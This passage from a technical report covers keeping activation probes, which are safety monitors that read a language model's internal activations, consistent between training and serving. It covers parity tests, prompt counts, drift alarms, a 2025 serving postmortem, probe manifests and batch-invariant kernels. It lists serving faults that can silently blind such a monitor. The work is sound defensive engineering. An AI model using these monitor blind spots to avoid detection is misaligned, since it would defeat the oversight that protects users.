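where both errors are distances from the float32 result. A ratio near 1 means that the served run is about as inaccurate as bfloat16 normally is, and a ratio of 1.5 or more counts as a failure. In AWS's sample output, a fixed limit of 1% flags the model's final output, which is off by 38%. In the three-run sample, the ratio for the same part is only 1.14, so it passes. The two samples may come from different runs, but they illustrate why a fixed limit can raise false alarms.

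AWS also compares the distributions of the two sets of errors and claims that a minimum overlap of 0.99 suits any model. But its own passing example has an overlap of 0.984 at the final output, so even this limit seems to need adjusting.

A developer can first run both pipelines in float32. Correct runs then agree to about six digits, so a wrong hook or a missing token is easy to spot. The developer still has to repeat the test in the production format, because the engine may use different routines for that format.

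### Which test shows which fault?

The table lists the first test that should fail for each fault, assuming everything else is correct. "Reasoned" means the answer follows from how the fault works. No one seems to have published experiments that introduce these faults on purpose and record which test catches them.

| Fault | First test to fail | Typical sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled start token | Token numbers | One extra token at the beginning | Reasoned |
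| Missing cached tokens | Count and position | 100 activations instead of 1,000 | Reasoned |
| Neighbouring layer | Distance per layer | A better match with the next layer's training vector | Reasoned |
| Missing residual | Distance and cosine | Both are far from normal | Reasoned |
| Normalised vector | Distance per layer | Wrong length, but often a high cosine | Reasoned |
| Quantised weights | Distance per layer, or scores if the distance is within tolerance | An error slightly larger than rounding noise | Partly measured |

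The measurements in the last row come from early FP8 experiments by Ong and colleagues. They could distinguish FP8 runs from bfloat16 runs, but only by a small margin, and they suspect the method would be reliable only if the hardware and attention routine were the same. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. A short fine-tune can multiply a probe's false-positive rate, so passing the distance test isn't enough when the weights have changed.

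A test that covers only middle layers can miss a normalised vector, because Hugging Face's library may normalise only the last layer's vector. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), one probe happened to use the last layer, so it read a normalised vector while the others read the raw residual stream.

How the prompts are sent matters as much as their content. Sending each prompt twice tests the cache, and sending many at once tests whether the hook mixes up different users' activations. Some prompts should be long enough that the engine splits them into chunks.

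### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a probe should flag 1% of benign prompts, and the developer wants to notice if the rate has doubled. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed. To detect a true rate of 2% with a probability of 80%, the normal approximation gives

n = (1.645 · √(0.01 · 0.99) + 0.842 · √(0.02 · 0.98))² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 792

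so about 800 benign prompts. The approximation is slightly optimistic because the number of flags is a whole number. With 800 prompts, the alarm has to wait for 14 flags to stay under the 5% limit, and the probability of reaching 14 at a true rate of 2% is only about 73%. Roughly 900 prompts give 80%.

A fall in the rate is harder to detect. By the same approximation, a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 2,000 prompts. Stricter thresholds require many more, and detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 16,000.

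Comparing probe scores can reveal a mismatch with far fewer prompts than comparing verdicts. If benign scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising every score by 0.27 doubles the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. Detecting that shift takes about 83 prompts if the developer knows only the old average score, and a handful if the developer has the old scores for the same prompts. This advantage disappears if the fault affects only unusual prompts with scores near the threshold, so a developer still needs the larger set of prompts used to compare verdicts.

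The test set also needs some labelled harmful prompts, for the same reason as after a change of weights.

### Checks on live traffic

A parity test before release covers only the servers and settings that someone thought to test. Four more checks can run while the service is in use.

The developer can send known test prompts through the whole service, starting where a user's message would enter, and compare the scores with stored values. This checks every step from the chat template to the threshold, but it can miss a fault that affects only some servers. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, it takes about 370 test requests to have a 95% chance of reaching that server at least once. Much of the text in repeated prompts is also already cached, so the check may rarely test the uncached path.

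Replaying a sample of real traffic through the training code covers conversations that nobody would have thought to write. Breck and colleagues recommend giving each logged example an identifier so that its training and serving values can be compared. The log should include both the original messages and the served token numbers, because a replay from the tokens alone can't detect a template mismatch, and a replay from the messages alone may not distinguish a template mismatch from later faults. A random sample also contains few harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one.

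Storing full activations for the replay takes a lot of space. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ong and colleagues reduce 262 KB per 32 tokens to 258 bytes by encoding only the 128 largest components. *DiFR* (2025) instead uses random projections to turn each activation into a much shorter list of numbers. Both methods were designed to detect a changed model, so they may miss a small change that affects a probe. For example, the probe may give most weight to components outside the largest 128. The probe's score takes only four bytes per token and shows whether the probe is affected, though not why.

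Monitoring the distribution of scores can reveal a mismatch without replay. Breck and colleagues suggest comparing statistics such as the minimum, maximum and average between training and serving. This can reveal a large shift within minutes on a busy service, but it misses faults that affect few requests or cancel out on average.

Finally, an alarm on invalid values should go off at the first NaN or infinity. It takes little compute and rarely gives a false alarm, but it can't detect the faults in the table, because they all normally produce finite numbers.

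### Why a drift alarm is ambiguous

A generic drift alarm reports that the distribution of scores has changed. The average score on live traffic is

average = Σ p(s) · f(s)

where p(s) is the share of conversations of type s and f(s) is the score that the serving pipeline gives them. New user behaviour changes p, while a pipeline fault changes f, and the average doesn't show which of the two has changed. If it rises by 0.1, the pipeline may have added 0.1 to every score, or a tenth of the traffic may now come from a new group of users whose conversations score 1 higher than usual.

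Looking at the whole distribution of scores instead of the average doesn't remove the ambiguity, because many pipeline faults change the distribution in ways that a different mix of conversations could too. The developer has to hold either the conversations or the pipeline constant. Test prompts hold the conversations constant, so if their scores move too, the pipeline has changed. Shire and Kim's estimate of the false-positive rate also uses stored prompts for this reason. If only the live scores move, new user behaviour is the likelier explanation, although a fault that the test prompts don't trigger would look the same.

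### A serving fault that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how ordinary checks can miss serving faults for weeks. On August 5, 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were configured for a longer context window. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Some users had consistently bad results because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

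Two more bugs appeared in late August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler and could drop the most probable token from consideration. This compiler bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it behaved differently when debugging tools were switched on. That complicates parity tests, since attaching a hook also changes how the program runs.

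Before release, Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary deployments to a small group. These didn't catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also didn't immediately connect the spike in complaints on August 29 with that day's routine change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously in production.

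The postmortem is about answer quality and doesn't mention probes. The routing bug could have affected a probe if the other servers produced different activations. The other two bugs seem to have affected only the choice of tokens, so a parity test on stored text would probably have passed while the live model produced the wrong words. More importantly, Anthropic began investigating because users complained, but users don't see a probe's scores, and someone whose harmful request goes unnoticed has no reason to report it.

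### When prompts can't be stored

Privacy rules slowed the investigation, because Anthropic limits when engineers can look at conversations that users haven't reported. Some companies can't keep conversations at all. In *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, ManikandanB asks vLLM's forum for a way to collect only summaries, such as the running maximum, average size and histogram of each activation component. ManikandanB wants them for quantising a model, but they would also help with a probe. An apparently automated reply found no built-in option.

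If a linear probe reads one token per request, the developer can compute its average score exactly from the average activation x̄, as w·x̄ + b. Comparing x̄ with the average training activation at each layer also helps to identify a wrong hook. The average size of the activation's components would show whether the vector had been normalised. A histogram of the number of tokens captured per request could reveal that cached tokens are missing.

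Averages are less informative about the tail of the score distribution, where a probe's flags come from. Even computing the variance of the scores from stored summaries requires the full covariance matrix of the activations, which has almost 17 million entries for 4,096 dimensions. Keeping a histogram of the scores is much simpler. None of these summaries can show whether an individual request got the right score, and a change in them is as ambiguous as any other drift alarm.

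Engineers can still compare the two pipelines directly without an archive. The service can pass a small sample of requests to the training code while they are in memory, record only the differences in token count, activation and score, and then delete the text. Each sampled request needs a second forward pass, and if the scores disagree, engineers can't examine the conversation afterwards and would have to reproduce the fault with their own prompts.

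Activations are computed from the text and may reveal parts of it, so keeping them after deleting the text is not a safe compromise. Breck and colleagues advise controlling access to pipeline data as tightly as access to raw user data, and making sure that when users ask for their data to be deleted, it is deleted from the pipeline too.

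## How can training and serving be kept the same?

A developer can train the probe on activations from the serving engine, have both pipelines call the same extraction code, or run a separate forward pass over the finished text just for the probe. These designs remove different mismatches, and a developer can combine them.

| Design | What becomes the same | What can still differ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
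| Train on the engine's activations | Weights, low-level routines, hook | Settings and load during extraction and in production | New extraction and training when the engine changes |
| Share the extraction code | Template, choice of tokens, standardisation, score | The forward pass | Code that works on partial texts and inside the engine |
| Separate pass over the finished text | Everything from the tokens to the score | The text that the model generates | A second forward pass and a later verdict |

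### Training on the engine's activations

The developer can send the labelled texts through the serving engine, save the activations at the hook, and fit the probe's weights, standardisation and threshold to them. Even a misplaced hook may then do little harm. In the earlier example, a probe trained on the full residual stream failed when the hook read only the MLP output. A probe trained on MLP outputs from that hook would at least have weights suited to the vectors it receives.

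The best evidence for using the engine's own routines comes from reinforcement learning, where the training code recomputes the probabilities of tokens that the serving engine generated. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of these probabilities matched bit for bit for Llama-3.1-8B. With SGLang's standard settings and a trainer based on Hugging Face's library, between 1.0% and 47.7% matched. Batch-invariant routines made each side consistent with itself, but raised the match only to between 9.9% and 63.9% because the two sides used different routines. All of the probabilities matched when the trainer used the serving engine's routines and settings. A probe doesn't need identical bits, so these results don't show how much accuracy a probe would lose.

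Storage depends on which tokens the probe reads. For 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, one layer's activations, with 4,096 components per token, take 41 GB in a 16-bit format, but the activations for just the last token of each text take 82 MB.

Training on the engine's activations doesn't replace a parity test, because the extraction run may still differ from production. vLLM's built-in extraction uses a dummy model in place of the draft model, while the production server may use a real one. If production captures activations with another tool, the training activations should come from that tool too. An offline run also tends to send each text once, so a hook that misses cached tokens may go unnoticed.

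### Sharing the extraction code

The training and serving pipelines can both pass token numbers and layer outputs to one function, which selects the tokens, standardises the activations and computes the score. This prevents mistakes such as forgetting the standardisation in one of two copies of the code.

The function has to work on partial texts, because a serving engine delivers activations in chunks and then one token at a time. So it keeps a running state, such as a total and a count for a mean probe. The training code can call it in the same way, splitting each text at random points. If moving the splits changes the score by more than rounding error, the function has a bug.

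The forward passes can still differ when training and serving share code. Hugging Face's library and vLLM count layers differently and may return different parts of the residual stream. Each needs a small adapter that returns the same chosen vector, such as the full stream after 20 layers, and the adapters have to be checked with a parity test.

Both pipelines should also exchange token numbers instead of text. Speculators, vLLM's library for training draft models, applies the chat template once, tokenises the conversation, and saves the token numbers with a mask that marks the assistant's tokens (vLLM, 2025). A probe's developer could use such a mask to record which tokens to average. However, the token numbers should come from the template that live requests go through. If the research script produces them and sends them to the engine, the two pipelines will agree in every test even though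 real users' messages pass through a different template.

### A separate pass over the finished text

In this design, the served model generates its answer as usual. A second process then runs the complete list of tokens through the model in one pass, with fixed software and settings, and applies the probe. Training uses the same process. Chunks, cached prefixes, rejected draft tokens and other users' requests no longer affect the activations the probe receives.

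The extra pass gives up most of the compute savings that made probes attractive. It processes every token again, although it can stop at the probe's layer. For the probe by McKenzie and colleagues, which reads layer 31 of 80, that is still about 40% of a full pass. The separate classifier in Anthropic's 2025 comparison added only about 25%. Running the pass only on conversations that a live probe has flagged takes less compute, but it can't catch the ones that the live probe missed. The result also arrives after the answer is complete, so the service must hold the answer back to be able to block it.

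Because this pass doesn't have to keep up with live traffic, the developer can choose the shape of every batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) shows that fixing the shape can make ordinary GPU routines reproducible. The method sorts prompts into length classes, pads each prompt to the width of its class and keeps the number of rows constant. In the paper's tests, a prompt's results stayed identical to the bit when the other prompts in its batch changed. The method was 0.5% to 0.8% slower than standard batching in PyTorch.

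Even with a fixed shape, results can differ between runs if the routine itself varies. Qi and colleagues repeatedly ran the same prompt on an H100 GPU with a batch size of 1 and got different answers until they switched off the default attention routine. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidate tokens.

Khatri recommends three options for probes that read answers: re-encoding the generated text in a fixed way, using batch-invariant decoding, or measuring the probe's flip rate. His results suggest that re-encoding would prevent few flips, because nearly all of them came from runs where the model wrote different text, and each text would still get its own score. Re-encoding is more useful for audits, because an investigator can reproduce an alert from the stored tokens.

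### The precedent of draft models

The closest documented precedent is the draft models used in speculative decoding. Some of them, such as EAGLE-3, take the main model's hidden states as input, so their developers, like a probe's, have to keep those states the same in training and serving.

Schmitt-Ulms describes two older ways to collect hidden states for training. One uses Hugging Face's library, which loses vLLM's speed and introduces "a whole class of potential bugs" from small mismatches with vLLM's hidden states. The other patches vLLM's internal code, and developers have to fix the patches as vLLM changes. Before version 0.5.0, Speculators patched vLLM and had to switch off features such as prefix caching. vLLM 0.18 built hidden-state extraction into the engine, and Speculators adopted this built-in method.

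Draft models also need explicit information about normalisation. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) describes a new version that can feed back hidden states taken after normalisation. Developers select its features in a configuration file, and it removes hard-coded assumptions about the main model's hidden states.

No published case seems to isolate a hidden-state mismatch and measure how far it lowered the acceptance rate, the share of drafted tokens that the main model accepts. The reported drops have other possible causes:

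- In *Spec decode with eagle get very low Draft acceptance rate*, a user of vLLM 0.7.3 reports a very low rate with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The example request uses an older plain-text chat format instead of Llama 3's template, so the wrong template is a plausible cause.
- In *EAGLE3 acceptance rate varies significantly across prompt distributions*, a user reports rates of 20% or more on many code prompts, but only 5 accepted tokens out of 624 on real business requests. The user suspects that the draft model's training data didn't resemble the business requests. That seems more likely than a wrong hook, which should have affected the code prompts too.
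- Baseten's *Live draft model training for speculative decoding* claims a 20% higher median acceptance rate after training on hidden states from live serving. This changes the training texts as well as the source of the hidden states, so either could explain the gain. Baseten also sells model serving.

A mismatched draft model is less dangerous than a mismatched probe because the main model checks every drafted token, whereas nothing checks a probe's outputs in this way. A bad draft model slows the service without changing its answers, and the engine can report the falling acceptance rate.

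### A manifest for the probe

A probe's file should include a manifest, a list of the conditions under which its weights and threshold are valid. When a server starts, it compares the manifest with its own settings. Some differences should stop the server from starting, while others should trigger a parity test.

| Field | What to record | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model name, hash of the original weights and of any adapter | Block |
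| Tokeniser and template | Hashes of both, and the token numbers of a few reference conversations | Block |
| Hook | Layer, numbering convention, position relative to normalisation | Block |
| Tokens | Which tokens the probe reads and how it combines them | Block |
| Standardisation | Means and standard deviations | Block |
| Threshold | Its value, a hash of the data that set it, and the pipeline that scored them | Block |
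| Quantisation | Method and number of bits for weights, activations and KV cache | Parity test |
| Precision | Number formats of the model, the saved activation and the score | Parity test |
| Engine | Version, capture tool and attention routine | Parity test |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs, and how the model is split among them | Parity test |
| Scheduling | Chunked prefill, prefix caching and draft model | Parity test |

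A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Each blocking field either has one correct value or often damages the probe when it differs. The other fields can differ harmlessly.

Duan's results are the reason to treat new weights and quantisation differently. Large drops in AUROC were rare after quantisation and common after fine-tuning. With any cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of large drops was below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every type of fine-tuning. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to protect private data, also reports little sensitivity to the number of bits. But its probes trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers of the instruction-tuned version, and the paper advises retraining after fine-tuning.

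Quantisation also changes the weight file, so its hash won't match the original's. The manifest therefore needs separate fields for the original's hash and the quantisation method. Merging an adapter changes the file too, although Duan found that it makes almost no difference to the probe. After testing the merged file once, a developer can add its hash to an approved list.

A template's hash doesn't cover everything the template inserts, such as the current date or a system prompt stored elsewhere. The reference conversations catch differences in this inserted text. If the date is supposed to change, the test should set it to a fixed value.

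Engine versions need testing because their effects are hard to predict. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared four inference engines on a maths benchmark at batch size 4. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.62% in both SGLang and Hugging Face's library but only 74.07% in LMDeploy, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by at most 0.22 points. These results measure the models' answers rather than probe scores, but they suggest that an engine change that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

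### A release check

The following check assumes that the manifest comes with test prompts and with their tokens, activations and scores from the training pipeline.

```
actual = settings read from the running engine

for field in blocking_fields:
    if actual[field] != manifest[field]:
        refuse to start

if these exact settings have not passed before:
    for prompt in test_prompts (alone, repeated, in a full batch):
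        require same tokens and same token positions
        require activation distance <= tolerance for that layer
        require score difference <= score tolerance
    require false-positive rate within the allowed range
    require true-positive rate >= minimum
    save the settings and results as a pass
```

The serving settings must be read from the running engine, because a configuration file may omit defaults such as chunked prefill. Every server should compare its settings with those used in training each time it starts. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, some requests reached servers with a different configuration, which a check on one server could have missed. The full parity test only has to run once for each combination of settings.

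The allowed range depends on the number of prompts. With a target of 1% and 10,000 benign prompts, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so about 95% of correct servers would pass if the allowed range were 0.8% to 1.2%.

The developer should set the probe's threshold using scores from the serving engine, even if the probe was trained on activations from research code. This corrects for any difference between the two pipelines that shifts all scores by the same amount.

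Shire and Kim set up a similar check before their fine-tuning experiments. An adapter has no effect before training, so they required the activations with an untrained adapter to match the original model's to within 0.0001 at every layer. If they did not match, they would report no results for adapters. Such a check takes little effort and can catch a badly loaded adapter or a misplaced hook before anyone interprets the scores.

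Zinkevich recommends checking a model right before exporting it to the serving system, because a problem found then needs only an email, while one that already affects users may require an urgent call to an engineer. He also advises giving every feature an owner. For a probe, someone should be responsible for the hook and have the authority to stop a release. The team must also decide in advance what happens when a check prevents a probe from starting. It could stop serving the model or send all traffic to another classifier, but starting the model without any monitor would defeat the purpose of the check.

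### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

Kernels are the low-level routines that run on a GPU. Batch-invariant kernels keep other requests in the batch from changing a request's result. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, an environment variable turns them on, but the feature is still in beta. SGLang has a similar deterministic mode.

Batch-invariant modes are slow because they must divide up the work the same way for small and large batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured one decode step at 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant ones. The batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens served per second by up to 74%.

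The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the number of GPUs:

| Engine and model | GPUs | Extra time in deterministic mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 1 | Mostly 25% to 45% | LMSYS, 2025 |
| SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 39% to 49% | Xin and colleagues, 2026 |
| SGLang, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long | Xin and colleagues, 2026 |
| vLLM, the same two models | 4 | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long | Xin and colleagues, 2026 |

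The much larger figures for 2026 come from larger models on several GPUs, and the worst ones seem to come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. They aren't evidence that SGLang's mode has become slower, since the first two rows are similar. A service can't easily limit the slowdown to a few requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

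Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad every decode batch to the same size, which cut the decode step from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and fix only the few values that the engine uses to choose among them. On the larger models, generating each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the standard settings. Both teams tested their own systems. Xin and colleagues' fixed values also have to suit the traffic. In the worst case, values tuned for another kind of traffic made the service 4.17 times as slow as well-tuned ones. These values belong in the manifest because changing them can change the activations.

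Batch invariance holds only within one deployment. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee it across changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or tensor parallelism. A batch-invariant vLLM server can therefore still produce different values from Hugging Face's library for every activation. Some quantised models need further changes to be batch-invariant. If the engine rounds all activations in a batch with one shared FP8 scale, a large value in one user's request changes the rounding in the other requests. Xin and colleagues say that batch-invariant FP8 needs a fixed scale or a separate one for each token.

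Support for other features is also incomplete. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a list of planned work, still includes speculative decoding and prefix caching. The prefix caching entry may be out of date, because Xin and colleagues found no differences when they ran vLLM's batch-invariant mode with prefix caching on.

### When exact identity isn't worth the cost

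For probes that read the prompt, batch-invariant kernels would rarely be worth a 40% slowdown on every request, unless an auditor needs exactly reproducible scores. In Khatri's study, changes in batch size and precision flipped only about one prompt verdict in 1,300. He concludes that developers can train such probes in one configuration and serve them in another.

This argument applies only to rounding. Matching the tokens, hook, standardisation and combination rule to those used in training adds almost no overhead when serving, and a mistake in any of them can make the probe useless.

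The case for batch-invariant decoding is stronger for probes that read answers, because it keeps the text itself from changing between runs. But if the probe judges the answer the user received, a different answer in another run isn't an error. A team that only wants accurate monitoring can measure the flip rate and accept it.

### Training on several configurations

Instead of making the pipelines identical, a developer could train one probe on activations from several of them. Suppose the training set contains each text twice, with activation x from one engine and x + δ from another. Let s be the probe's score for x, y the label, and e = w·δ the change in score. With squared error, the average loss over the two copies is

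½[(s − y)² + (s + e − y)²] = (s + e/2 − y)² + e²/4

The first term measures how far the average of the two scores is from the label. The second penalises any difference between the scores, so training favours weights that are insensitive to the change of engine. The probe may lose some accuracy if the directions that change with the engine also help to separate harmful from benign texts. It also learns nothing about configurations missing from the training set.

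No one seems to have tested this on activation probes. Khatri trained each probe in a single configuration. When he tested each probe in the number format it was trained in, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points between formats, so adding formats to the training set would probably help little. The method seems more promising for systematic differences, such as those between quantised and unquantised copies of a model in the same service. The anchored probes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* are an alternative there, since the version that reads six layers lost very little AUROC after quantisation. With either method, the developer should still set a separate threshold for each kind of server.
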